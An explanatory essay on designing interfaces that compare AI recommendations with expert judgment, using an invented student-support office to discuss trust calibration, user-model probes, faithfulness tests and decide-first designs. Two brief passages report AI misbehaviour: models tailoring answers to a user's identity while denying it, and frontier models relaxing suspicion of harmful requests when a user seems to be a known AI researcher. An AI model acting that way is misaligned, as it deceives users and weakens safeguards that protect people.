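# Designing interfaces that compare AI recommendations with expert judgment during a staged handover of decisions

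## What does it mean to compare an AI's recommendations with an expert's judgment?

Many institutions now use software that makes predictions about people and recommends what to do. Judges in much of the United States see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, hospitals run early-warning systems for sepsis, and universities flag students who may drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that in such systems a few decision-makers, such as teachers, doctors or caseworkers, can act on the algorithm's output or set it aside, while many more decision subjects can only respond, appeal or contest. The decision-makers were usually making these choices long before the software arrived. An institution that wants to hand some of the choices to the software therefore needs to know on which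 cases the software does at least as well as the decision-makers. The direct way to find out is to have both judge the same cases and check their answers against a better-informed one.

### An invented student-support office

Suppose a university has a student-support office whose advisers phone students who seem to be in trouble. The advisers have always chosen whom to call. The office now also has a system that estimates each student's risk of dropping out from grades, fee payments and logins to the course website, then recommends "call" or "no call". At the end of term, a panel of senior staff reads each student's full record, including anything learned later, and decides whether a call was warranted.

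Georgia State University ran something close to this from 2016, in a randomized trial with 1,037 students. Specially trained advisers used a risk predictor, regularly reviewed degree plans and held many meetings with students. After six years, their students' graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher than the control group's, though none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines the logs of 5,269 meetings to see what the advisers added. In one case, a student's medical condition ruled out long walks, so the adviser built a timetable around nearby classrooms. An algorithm using administrative data would not have had that information. The paper estimates that advisers plausibly drew on such knowledge in two out of three interventions, although its statistical test can only identify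 possible expertise, not prove it. The researchers also had no access to the historical risk scores, so even these unusually detailed logs cannot show how the algorithm's assessment of each student compared with the adviser's.

One reason to have a panel, rather than wait and see who drops out, is that the advisers' calls themselves change what happens. A student who got a call and stayed might have stayed anyway. Advisers also concentrate on students in difficulty, so the students they call can do worse on average than those they don't call, even if every call helps. Schechtman and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can establish from records of actions and outcomes alone that an adviser targeted an action expertly.

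The other reason is that a high risk of dropping out doesn't always mean a student needs a phone call. A student who is leaving for a good job may be certain to go and have no use for one. Liu and colleagues argue that accurate predictions often fail to improve outcomes, citing an observational study which suggested that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout had little or no effect on student success. The panel therefore rules on whether the student should get a call, since that is what both the adviser and the system decided.

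### The student, the adviser and the record of both

A *user model* is a system's representation of the person a decision is about, including their attributes, needs and likely behaviour. In the office, that person is the student. Research on AI-assisted decisions mostly uses "user" for the professional at the screen, but here the professional is the *operator*, or the *expert* when discussing their judgment. A system may also have an *operator model*, which represents how skilled an adviser is on a given kind of case and how far she trusts the AI.

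Suppose one adviser and the system both judge the same 200 students. The adviser records "call" or "no call" before the recommendation appears, which makes hers an *independent judgment*. Showing the two verdicts on the same student, in the same terms, is a *side-by-side comparison*. Once the panel has ruled, the invented results look like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 140 | 20 |
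| Adviser wrong | 30 | 10 |

The system is right about 170 students and the adviser about 160. An office that looked only at those totals might give the system every case, and it would lose the adviser's correct judgments on the 20 students whom only she got right. Suppose most of those 20 had told her about an illness or a death in the family, while most of the 30 whom only the system got right were quiet students who had been logging in less. The office then has some reason to give the system cases like the quiet students' and leave the adviser those involving illness or bereavement. To do so, it must know what kind of case each student presents, which the user model provides, and where this particular adviser is strong or weak, which the operator model provides. A colleague who is good at spotting the quiet students would justify a different split.

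The table depends on the adviser recording her own decision before she sees the AI's recommendation. If she decides only after reading it, her agreement could mean either that it persuaded her or that she already thought the same. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of studies that only count agreement with an AI, because the count leaves out whether the person was right beforehand and what the advice changed. Experiments conflict on whether deciding first also improves the adviser's final decision.

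### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is the adviser's expectation that the system will perform well. *Reliance* is whether she follows, adapts or rejects its recommendation. The distinction comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with other factors intervening between them. An adviser with forty students left to see on a Friday afternoon may follow recommendations she doesn't much believe in. Another may think well of the system but overrule it because she trusts her own judgment more. Lee and See report that operators tend to prefer manual control when they have high confidence in their own ability and low trust in the automation, and to prefer automation when the opposite is true.

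People's trust in an AI can be only loosely related to how often they agree with it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 online participants to imagine working in student support, a setting much like the invented office, and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about four of the students. Participants' trust ratings correlated with how often they agreed with the AI at only r = 0.25, so differences in one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. The stakes were only imagined, and the figure could be quite different for working advisers. Still, an office would be taking a large risk if it relied on a survey of its advisers' trust to infer how they behave.

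*Overreliance* means following the AI when it is wrong. For example, the adviser knows that a student's father has just died and plans to call. The system, based only on the student's good grades, recommends "no call", and she drops the plan. The panel later rules that a call was warranted. *Underreliance* means rejecting the AI when it is right. The system recommends a call to a student who has stopped logging in, but the adviser remembers him as cheerful in October and doesn't call. The panel later rules that she should have.

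We can't call a person's response to an AI's recommendation overreliance or underreliance until we know who was right. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions, which was underreliance only to the extent that the suggestions were good.

A high score also doesn't show that an adviser relies on the system well. If she copied every recommendation in the table, she would be right about 170 students, compared with 160 on her own, but she would overrely on the AI in the other 30 cases. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Of the 22 studies they found that measured it with objective metrics, 20 used novices, so most of what researchers know about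 it comes from people with no expert judgment to compare.

*Trust calibration* is how closely an operator's trust in the AI on a given kind of case matches the AI's reliability on that kind of case. An average across all cases can hide poor calibration. Suppose the system is right about 19 in 20 full-time students and 12 in 20 part-time students, and an adviser trusts it moderately on everyone. Her trust may look about right on average, but it is too low for full-time students and too high for part-time students. It lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and situations instead of to the system as a whole. One way to measure specificity is to group paired judgments by kind of case.

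A *staged handover* moves decisions from expert to AI in steps, each with defined permissions and conditions. The office might begin with a *silent trial*, in which the system runs on live cases but its outputs stay hidden from the advisers. Later, the advisers see the recommendations. Later still, a "no call" recommendation takes effect without review, but only for full-time students, and the office withdraws that permission if the panel finds too many students who needed a call. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's guidebook on designing AI products, similarly advises designers to "progressively increase automation under user guidance" and to automate more when trust is high or the risk of error is low. This is design advice, not a tested procedure, and high trust alone is a weak reason to automate more because people can trust a system for bad reasons.

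### Why the aim is warranted trust

The idea of calibrating trust comes from the study of cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See credit it to work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994, and their own review opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost the benefit. More trust would have helped the mills but not the ship, so the review's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

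Trust is also easy to raise without improving anything. Lee and See collect studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph made people trust a website or an article more. Without knowing how capable a system is, we can't tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement or a mistake. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) therefore excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation from their survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They kept 96 papers out of more than a thousand, and none of the studies took place in the field.

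*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An adviser who trusts the system because its screens look professional might, by luck, trust it to the right degree, but her trust would stay the same if a software update made the system worse.

Chance differences in first impressions can also affect how much people come to rely on a system. Lee and See describe a loop in which an operator who distrusts a system does not use it, so sees little of what it can do and continues to distrust it, while a colleague with a slightly better first impression ends up leaving everything to it. A side-by-side record of the AI's recommendations and the adviser's judgments interrupts that loop because it collects evidence about the system whether or not the adviser relies on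 it.

### What an explanation leaves out

Explaining the system's reasoning to an adviser does not replace comparing its recommendations with her judgment. She can learn from an explanation why the system recommends a call, such as two missed assignments and an unpaid fee. But she needs the comparison to learn how often it has been right about students she misjudged, which in the invented table is 30 out of 40. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right three times in four. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Decisions improved overall because people agreed more often with a mostly accurate AI, not because they got better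 at catching its errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations increased agreement whether or not the AI was correct, along with an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help because people cannot use them to check the answer.

A track record is an average, so it doesn't show whether a recommendation is right for the particular student an adviser is seeing. An explanation of the recommendation can help. Google PAIR points out that people who know what data a model uses can notice when they have a critical fact that it lacks. An adviser who sees that the recommendation is based on grades and logins knows that it didn't take the student's bereavement into account. Lee and See recommend showing both the automation's past performance and how it works, and the later experiments don't contradict this advice.

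Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options, and that researchers have applied it in medicine, law and finance without checking that these exist. The panel gives the invented office an answer to check against, though a human and fallible one, but it doesn't establish what the options are. The Georgia State student who could not walk far needed a different timetable. A panel that ruled only on phone calls would have marked "call" as correct without learning what made the meeting useful. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined choices, and whether to ring a student can be made into one. What to offer once the student picks up is much harder to score, so the office has less basis for handing that decision over.

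## How can the system's model of a user be shown and corrected?

An adviser can notice that the system is missing a student's bereavement only if she can see its model of the student. In the simplest design, this model is a list of attributes, such as "full-time", "fees overdue" and "works nights". A bare list mixes facts the student supplied last week with guesses the software made two years ago, so each entry needs its evidence and date. For example, "works nights" might be labelled "enrolment form, 14 September", and "probably commutes" might be labelled "inferred from campus wifi, October".

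Some systems instead keep a written profile, a paragraph about the person that people can read and edit. A large language model may hold what it infers about a student only in the numbers it computes while processing his emails, so someone has to extract those inferences before an adviser can read them.

### Evidence in layers

The evidence for thirty attributes won't fit on a screen that an adviser reads in a minute. Designers often use *progressive disclosure*, showing a summary first and the detail on request. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, came to recommend it after testing the E-meter, a program they built to rate how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed a single gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its contribution to the rating. Before trying them, 74 participants expected the word-by-word version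 to be more accurate. After writing with both, they split 37 to 37 over which they would use again.

Some participants found the colours distracting, though a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference. Others had spotted mistakes. The program marked the word "isolated" as unimportant, though one participant had used it to express their most negative thought. Both versions ran the same model, which used only individual words, but nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said they liked it because it took the whole context into account.

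In a second study, with 12 students, half could press a button to reveal the coloured words after they had finished writing. Several participants wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simplified feedback, partly because it hides potential errors while people form a rough idea of how the system works. That may suit a wellbeing app, but it is a bad approach for an adviser whose job includes catching errors. Her screen can save her reading time, but it shouldn't hide the evidence for the factors that drive the recommendation.

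Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation*, explained a user model in layers of detail. Their system, RIMA, recommends scientific papers based on interests it infers from a researcher's own publications. It shows the interests as a word cloud. Hovering over an interest shows whether RIMA inferred it from the publications or the researcher added it by hand. Clicking it opens the publications with the relevant words highlighted. A "How?" button opens a flowchart of the whole inference process, illustrated with example data.

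Thirty-one researchers rated all three levels and found the word cloud the most efficient. People who enjoy demanding mental work were more satisfied with the flowchart, and the rest were more satisfied with the word cloud, although several participants complained that the flowchart didn't use their own data. The evidence for matching the levels to personality is weak. The paper tested 42 links between a personal trait and a rating and found eight that were statistically significant, when chance would produce about two.

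The middle layer is probably the most useful for an adviser. One participant who reached it complained that the publication shown was not the study they had done, an error that a word cloud alone would be unlikely to reveal. But RIMA's participants were looking at models of themselves, and the study measured their impressions, not whether they corrected anything or got better recommendations.

### Profiles in plain language

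A fixed list of attributes can hold only what its designers thought to include. Recommender-system researchers have therefore been trying out short written profiles, which a language model writes from a person's history and a recommender then uses. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) contrasts such a profile with the usual string of numbers, which means nothing to a reader. The person can edit the written profile, for example by deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films.

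An edit is useful only if it changes the recommendations. *SteerEval* (2026) calls this property steerability and offers a benchmark for it. Steerability is hard to achieve in large recommenders because one component gathers candidates and others rank them. If a new interest reaches only the ranking step, the system can't promote items it never gathered. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender in live use that applies each edit at every step and gives it lasting precedence. Randomized tests showed that the gathering, placement and ranking of items all helped newly added interests appear in what people saw.

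Chat assistants can use written profiles too. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write summaries of its users. Answers personalized with these summaries won 72% of comparisons, against 28% for the default GPT-4o.

A profile can be convincing without helping the system much in making recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which how well people felt a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well the recommendations performed. An adviser who finds a student's written profile convincing has therefore learned little about whether to follow the recommendation.

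Prose can also blur the line between fact and guesswork. For example, a student's profile in a student-support office might read "Daniel works nights and is losing interest in his course." Daniel reported the night work on a form, while his loss of interest is a guess based on missed seminars, but the sentence presents both as fact. Each claim in such a profile would need its own source and date, just as the entries in a list do.

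### Reading what a language model has inferred

A language model's own account of what it has inferred about a user is unreliable. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, cite research in which models tailored their answers to the user's identity but generated text denying it. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those activations. To build one for level of education, for example, researchers run the model on many conversations for which they know the user's level, record the activations, *h*, and fit a set of weights, *p*, so that the weighted sum *p·h* is high for university-educated users and low for others. The same sum then gives a reading for a new conversation, without changing the language model.

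In a 2025 workshop paper, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions of this kind for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in several open-weight chatbots. In 2024 the group had already built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's current estimates of those four attributes beside the conversation and let the user change any of them. Changing one pushes the activations along the direction for the new value, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* the strength of the push. The chatbot then answers as if the new value were true of the user. In the group's user study, people liked seeing the estimates, used them to expose biased answers and felt more in control. But they could see at once when the chatbot had them wrong because they were reading about themselves, whereas an adviser reading about Daniel can't.

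Later research supports the claim that these readings are connected to what chatbots do. The 2025 paper used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cue affects the answer through a particular internal state, and concluded that the internal user model helps determine the response. Later research gives less support to the probes' accuracy. The dashboard's probes learned from conversations that a language model wrote to reflect particular kinds of user. Neplenbroek and colleagues object that such conversations convey identity mostly through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the stereotypes' effect.

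To separate the two, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. Their probes could identify users' groups perfectly from an introduction such as "I am a 16-year-old", but stereotypes could override that information later in the conversation. For example, a user who said he was a man and then asked about clothing design might register as a woman. All three models they tested made gender assumptions that contradicted what some users had said. Pushing the models' activations back towards the stated identity largely corrected this.

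In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested probes of this type on real conversations. Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar material but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on them. The scores measured agreement with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so a probe could score perfectly even if the model's inference about the user was false.

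Holmov and colleagues also averaged all the user representations in each of three models, and the average decoded as a middle-income European man with no particular politics, mostly at low confidence. If a screen always displays the likeliest group, this default could look like something the system had learned about Daniel. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave their probes a "no information" category, and an adviser's screen needs one too.

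All these probes require access to a model's activations, which an office that rents a closed commercial model usually won't have. Such models also respond to who they infer is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a particular well-known AI researcher. The office can still change what it tells the model about a student and compare the answers.

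### Does the attribute change the recommendation?

Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which users felt more satisfied with a newsfeed when they had placebo controls over it. A display therefore needs a stricter test than user satisfaction, usually called a test of *faithfulness*. A displayed attribute matters to a recommendation only if changing the attribute changes the recommendation. If *R*(*a*, *x*) is the system's output for a student with attribute *a* and other information *x*, the test compares *R*(*a*, *x*) with *R*(*a′*, *x*), where only the attribute is different.

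Suppose the office's system recommends a call when it estimates a student's risk of dropping out at 40% or more. Daniel's profile says "works nights". He has missed most of his morning seminars, but the system estimates his risk at 31% and recommends no call. The adviser changes only the job entry, to "does not work nights", and runs the system again. The estimate rises to 52%, and the recommendation becomes "call". The original entry was keeping the estimate down, so she has a good reason to check whether he still works nights. The entry dates from September. If he lost the job in October, the system has been giving his absences since then too little weight.

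If the estimate had stayed at 31%, correcting the entry would have made no difference to this recommendation, but she still couldn't conclude that the system doesn't use night work. It might infer the same information from Daniel's habit of logging in at three in the morning, which changing the label wouldn't remove. The attribute might also matter only for students who are behind on their fees. Repeating the edit on many students would help settle that. Comparing the scores as well as the recommendations also helps, since a rise from 31% to 38% shows that the attribute affects the estimate even though the recommendation stays the same.

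With a language model, a probe might detect "works nights" from Daniel's emails even though the recommendation doesn't use it. The model has to represent many things about a text, and a probe learns to find whatever correlates with its label. In a simplified case, the recommendation depends on the activations *h* only through one weighted sum, *w·h*, while the probe detects night work from another, *p·h*. If the two directions are at right angles, then *w·p* = 0, and moving the activations along *p* changes the probe's output but not the recommendation, because *w*·(*h* + *αp*) = *w·h*. A real model is far more complicated, but the same thing can happen in it, so even a highly accurate probe can't establish that an attribute affects the recommendation.

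Internal edits can change answers they weren't meant to affect. When Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a different value of one attribute, 78% of its answers about that attribute flipped, but so did 37% of its answers about other attributes. Random pushes of the same size flipped 13% of answers in Llama and 27% in another model, Qwen3-8B. The test therefore needs a control, such as an edit that should make no difference, to measure how much the output changes anyway.

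Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, extended the test to actual recommendations. They asked five models for films at the end of matched conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their race, gender or age. For the hints that shifted recommendations most consistently, larger internal differences went with larger shifts, with correlations of up to 0.87. Hints that a user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints that a user was white shifted none. The hints also introduced topics of their own, so the study doesn't show how far the models were responding to identity itself.

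The researchers then tried to remove the influence of one attribute while leaving another intact. Content associated with the target attribute fell significantly in seven of 18 settings, and the other attribute's content stayed unchanged in only three of those. Telling the model to ignore demographics generally worked less well than editing the activations, and in one model the instruction sometimes pushed recommendations further towards the stereotype. An office that deletes an attribute or tells a language model to disregard it should rerun the cases to see what changed.

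### What clinicians ask and what developers offer

Some operators already run a rough version of this test by hand. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports that one clinician would enter an unusually fit 80-year-old's age as 70 to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This shows how much the prediction depends on age, but the new prediction may still be wrong for this patient, who may not resemble a typical 70-year-old either. A system could support the habit with a separate "what if" field, so that nobody later mistakes 70 for the patient's real age.

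That paper reanalyses interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The team reported on the same interviews earlier in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). Most of the clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom it left out. They also wanted to know when a prediction was good enough to base a treatment decision on.

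Developers tend to report the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people who will have an outcome above people who won't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular clinical question. One of the AI experts conceded that developers maximize the AUC even though it describes the whole population, and suspected that most doctors assume it applies equally to every subgroup. The two groups agreed on a good deal, including that clinicians should know about the training data. The experts also suggested showing how uncertain each prediction is.

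The researchers showed all participants three existing formats for describing a model. The Model Card is written mainly for developers, Model Facts borrows from drug labels, and TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for academic papers. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but found none of the formats sufficient. They wanted a summary inside the clinical software, with more detail on request. They disagreed about warnings. Some experts wanted the software to block its use for patients outside its intended scope, while some clinicians wanted to make that decision themselves and doubted that anyone would read pop-ups.

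This was a small group of volunteers from specialized hospitals, and what people say they need may not improve their decisions. Intensive-care staff raised a similar concern in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, where one participant asked, "What am I trusting it for?" What a tool is trusted for can affect treatment. Mingels and colleagues describe a tool for estimating recurrence risk in breast cancer patients who had completed curative treatment. People used it to guide decisions about initial therapy instead, and it gave inadequate recommendations.

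In Daniel's case, the clinicians would mainly ask how many night workers the system learned from. If there were 12 among 9,000 students, the jump from 31% to 52% would be based on very little data. The entry would pass the faithfulness test, but the adviser would still have little reason to believe the estimate.

### Who may correct the profile

People using a film recommender are the best authorities on their own taste. Daniel is likewise the best authority on whether he works nights, but not on his risk of dropping out. If he dreads the phone call, he also has a reason to make himself sound fine. The adviser has blind spots too. A workable rule, proposed here but untested, would let Daniel correct facts about himself and let either him or the adviser dispute an inference, but let nobody overwrite the risk estimate. An adviser who still disagrees with the estimate once the facts are right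 could overrule the recommendation.

Letting her change the estimate directly would spoil the side-by-side comparison. If she could adjust it until the system agreed with her, the record would contain her own opinion twice. Even an honest factual correction changes what the comparison measures, because the second recommendation depends partly on her knowledge. The log should therefore keep the recommendations from before and after each correction. An invented entry for Daniel might look like this:

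| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works nights | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Enrolment form, 14 September | Phone call with Daniel, 25 November |
| Entered by | Daniel | Adviser |
| Estimated risk | 31% | 52% |
| Recommendation | No call | Call |

If the panel rules that Daniel needed a call, the office can count the original recommendation as wrong and trace the mistake to an out-of-date fact. Several such entries would be a reason to ask students about their jobs more often before paying for a better algorithm.

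A correction must also survive the system's next automatic update, or the old value may come back. *CLEAR* therefore gives people's edits lasting precedence. That works for taste in films, but a correction about Daniel's night work would be out of date if he started another night job in January. A correction to a fact like this should have a date on which someone checks it again.

The office can't count on students to find every error. Springer and Whittaker describe research on a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users readily deferred to it, and one said, "that's who the system says I am". A student may accept a wrong description just as readily, particularly if it appears on an official university page.

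### Sensitive inferences

An adviser might reasonably expect to see that a student works nights. Holmov and colleagues also read estimates of users' income, political orientation and emotional state from language models. If the office showed the adviser such readings, she would see things that Daniel never told the university and that might be false. They could also influence the judgment she is supposed to make independently. The researchers warn that their readings may reflect stereotypes and that nobody should use them to make decisions about individuals.

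However, hiding an inference from advisers doesn't remove its influence on the recommendation, and can make that influence harder to find. The influence can be harmful. Yan and colleagues cite research in which a person's dialect alone led language models to propose harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs. An office could ask an auditor to run the faithfulness test on sensitive attributes across many students and report only the totals. Advisers would see only the attributes that the office had decided should count.

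An effect can be useful, as Yan and colleagues point out with the example of recommending suitable films to a child. If the auditor found that students whom the system took to be poor got more calls, the office would have to decide whether that was prejudice or a sensible response to money trouble. Fewer calls would be much harder to defend.

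## Should the expert judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation?

The system has usually made its recommendation by the time an adviser opens Daniel's file. The office can show it at the top of the page or hide it until she has recorded her own decision. This choice affects how she decides, how long she takes and what the office can learn from her decision.

In an *AI-first* order, the expert sees the recommendation along with the file. In an *expert-first* order, she records "call" or "no call", then sees the recommendation and may change her mind. In a *joint reveal*, she also records her verdict first, but the interface then shows both verdicts together and points out where they differ.

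| Order | Anchoring | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's answer can shape her judgment from the start | Usually quickest | One decision, already exposed to the AI |
| Expert first | Her first answer comes before the AI's; her final answer may still drift towards it | An extra step | Her first answer, the recommendation and her final answer |
| Joint reveal | The same for her, but a language model that reads her answer may drift towards it | An extra step, plus reading the comparison | Both verdicts and their differences, if the AI also commits separately |

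*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 online participants rate Amazon products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary, in one order or the other. The AI summary moved opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. An adviser may therefore misjudge how much a recommendation swayed her.

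### Why the record needs an untouched judgment

A large number of cases doesn't make up for failing to record the expert's judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which an AI offered clinicians a list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits, and the AI's top suggestion in 60.9%. Because they could see the list, the review treats these figures as agreement, not as an unbiased measure of accuracy.

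If the adviser records her own estimate first, the office can measure the AI's influence on her. Suppose she puts Daniel's risk of dropping out at 30%, the system says 52%, and she settles on 41%. Researchers call her first estimate *I*, the advice *A* and her final estimate *F*, and compute the *weight of advice* as (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*). Her weight is 11/22, or 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the system's.

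If her first estimate had also been 52%, the formula would divide by zero. Yes-or-no decisions have the same limitation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision and the advice agree. In the invented table of 200 students, the adviser and the system gave the same verdict on 150, so only the other 50 could show whether she follows the system's advice.

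The office can also use the advisers' first answers to assess their final decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's own predictions and the AI's to calculate how well the best possible combination of the two would do. With only the final decisions, the office couldn't tell how close its advisers came to that limit.

AI recommendations can also change how people decide without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received AI recommendations were as accurate as the other groups but more inclined to give a positive answer than a control group. An alternative design, built around hypotheses instead of a recommendation, caused no significant shift in that inclination, though people took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9. An adviser who always sees the recommendation first might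 likewise start calling more students than she otherwise would, and the office would have no record of her unaided judgments for comparison.

### How deciding first became a safeguard

Asking for a first answer began as a way to study advice. In a *judge-advisor system*, a study design dating to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, one person makes a judgment, receives advice and then makes a final judgment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same three stages, with an AI as the advisor, to measure reliance by comparing the two judgments.

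Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued for having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion, as a way to improve decisions. They called this a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Their online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

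When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs picked its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately, but people with no AI picked it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The main analysis pooled the three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

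Experiments in radiology have shown that a wrong suggestion can badly mislead specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

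Experience gave stronger protection against the AI's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without the AI.

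People may also look less carefully after an AI reports no findings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cases. An expert who judges first has at least examined the case before the AI's result can reassure her.

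None of these radiology experiments compared seeing the AI's recommendation first with judging the case first, so they establish the danger but don't test whether judging first reduces it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes forming a hypothesis before consulting the system in its ideal of "calibrated reliance", but presents this as a conceptual framework, not an observed pattern.

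### Fewer bad agreements, little gain in accuracy

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation separately from other kinds of forcing. Their online participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%.

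In the first experiment, with no timer on screen, people who decided first matched the AI's inferior or wrong answers 37% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw the recommendation first. This gap in overreliance was not among the significant differences in the follow-up tests. People who decided first took 65 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 for the other group, and the two groups' average scores were almost identical.

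In a second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without a timer throughout. Under time pressure, deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation significantly reduced overreliance, but it took longer and again left accuracy about the same. Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, time or overreliance. This suggests that deciding first is most useful when people are in a hurry, although they are also the most likely to resent the extra step.

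In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs, checking each dog for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments immediately, while eight recorded their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the expert-first group 65%. Recording an assessment first took no extra time on average, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference.

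Those who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful than the AI-first group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the AI-first group and 94% for the AI alone. Deciding first kept them from following some of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also some of its correct ones.

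The benefit of deciding first often disappears because gains on cases where the AI is wrong can be offset by losses on cases where it is right. Suppose deciding first raises accuracy by *g* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the overall change is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

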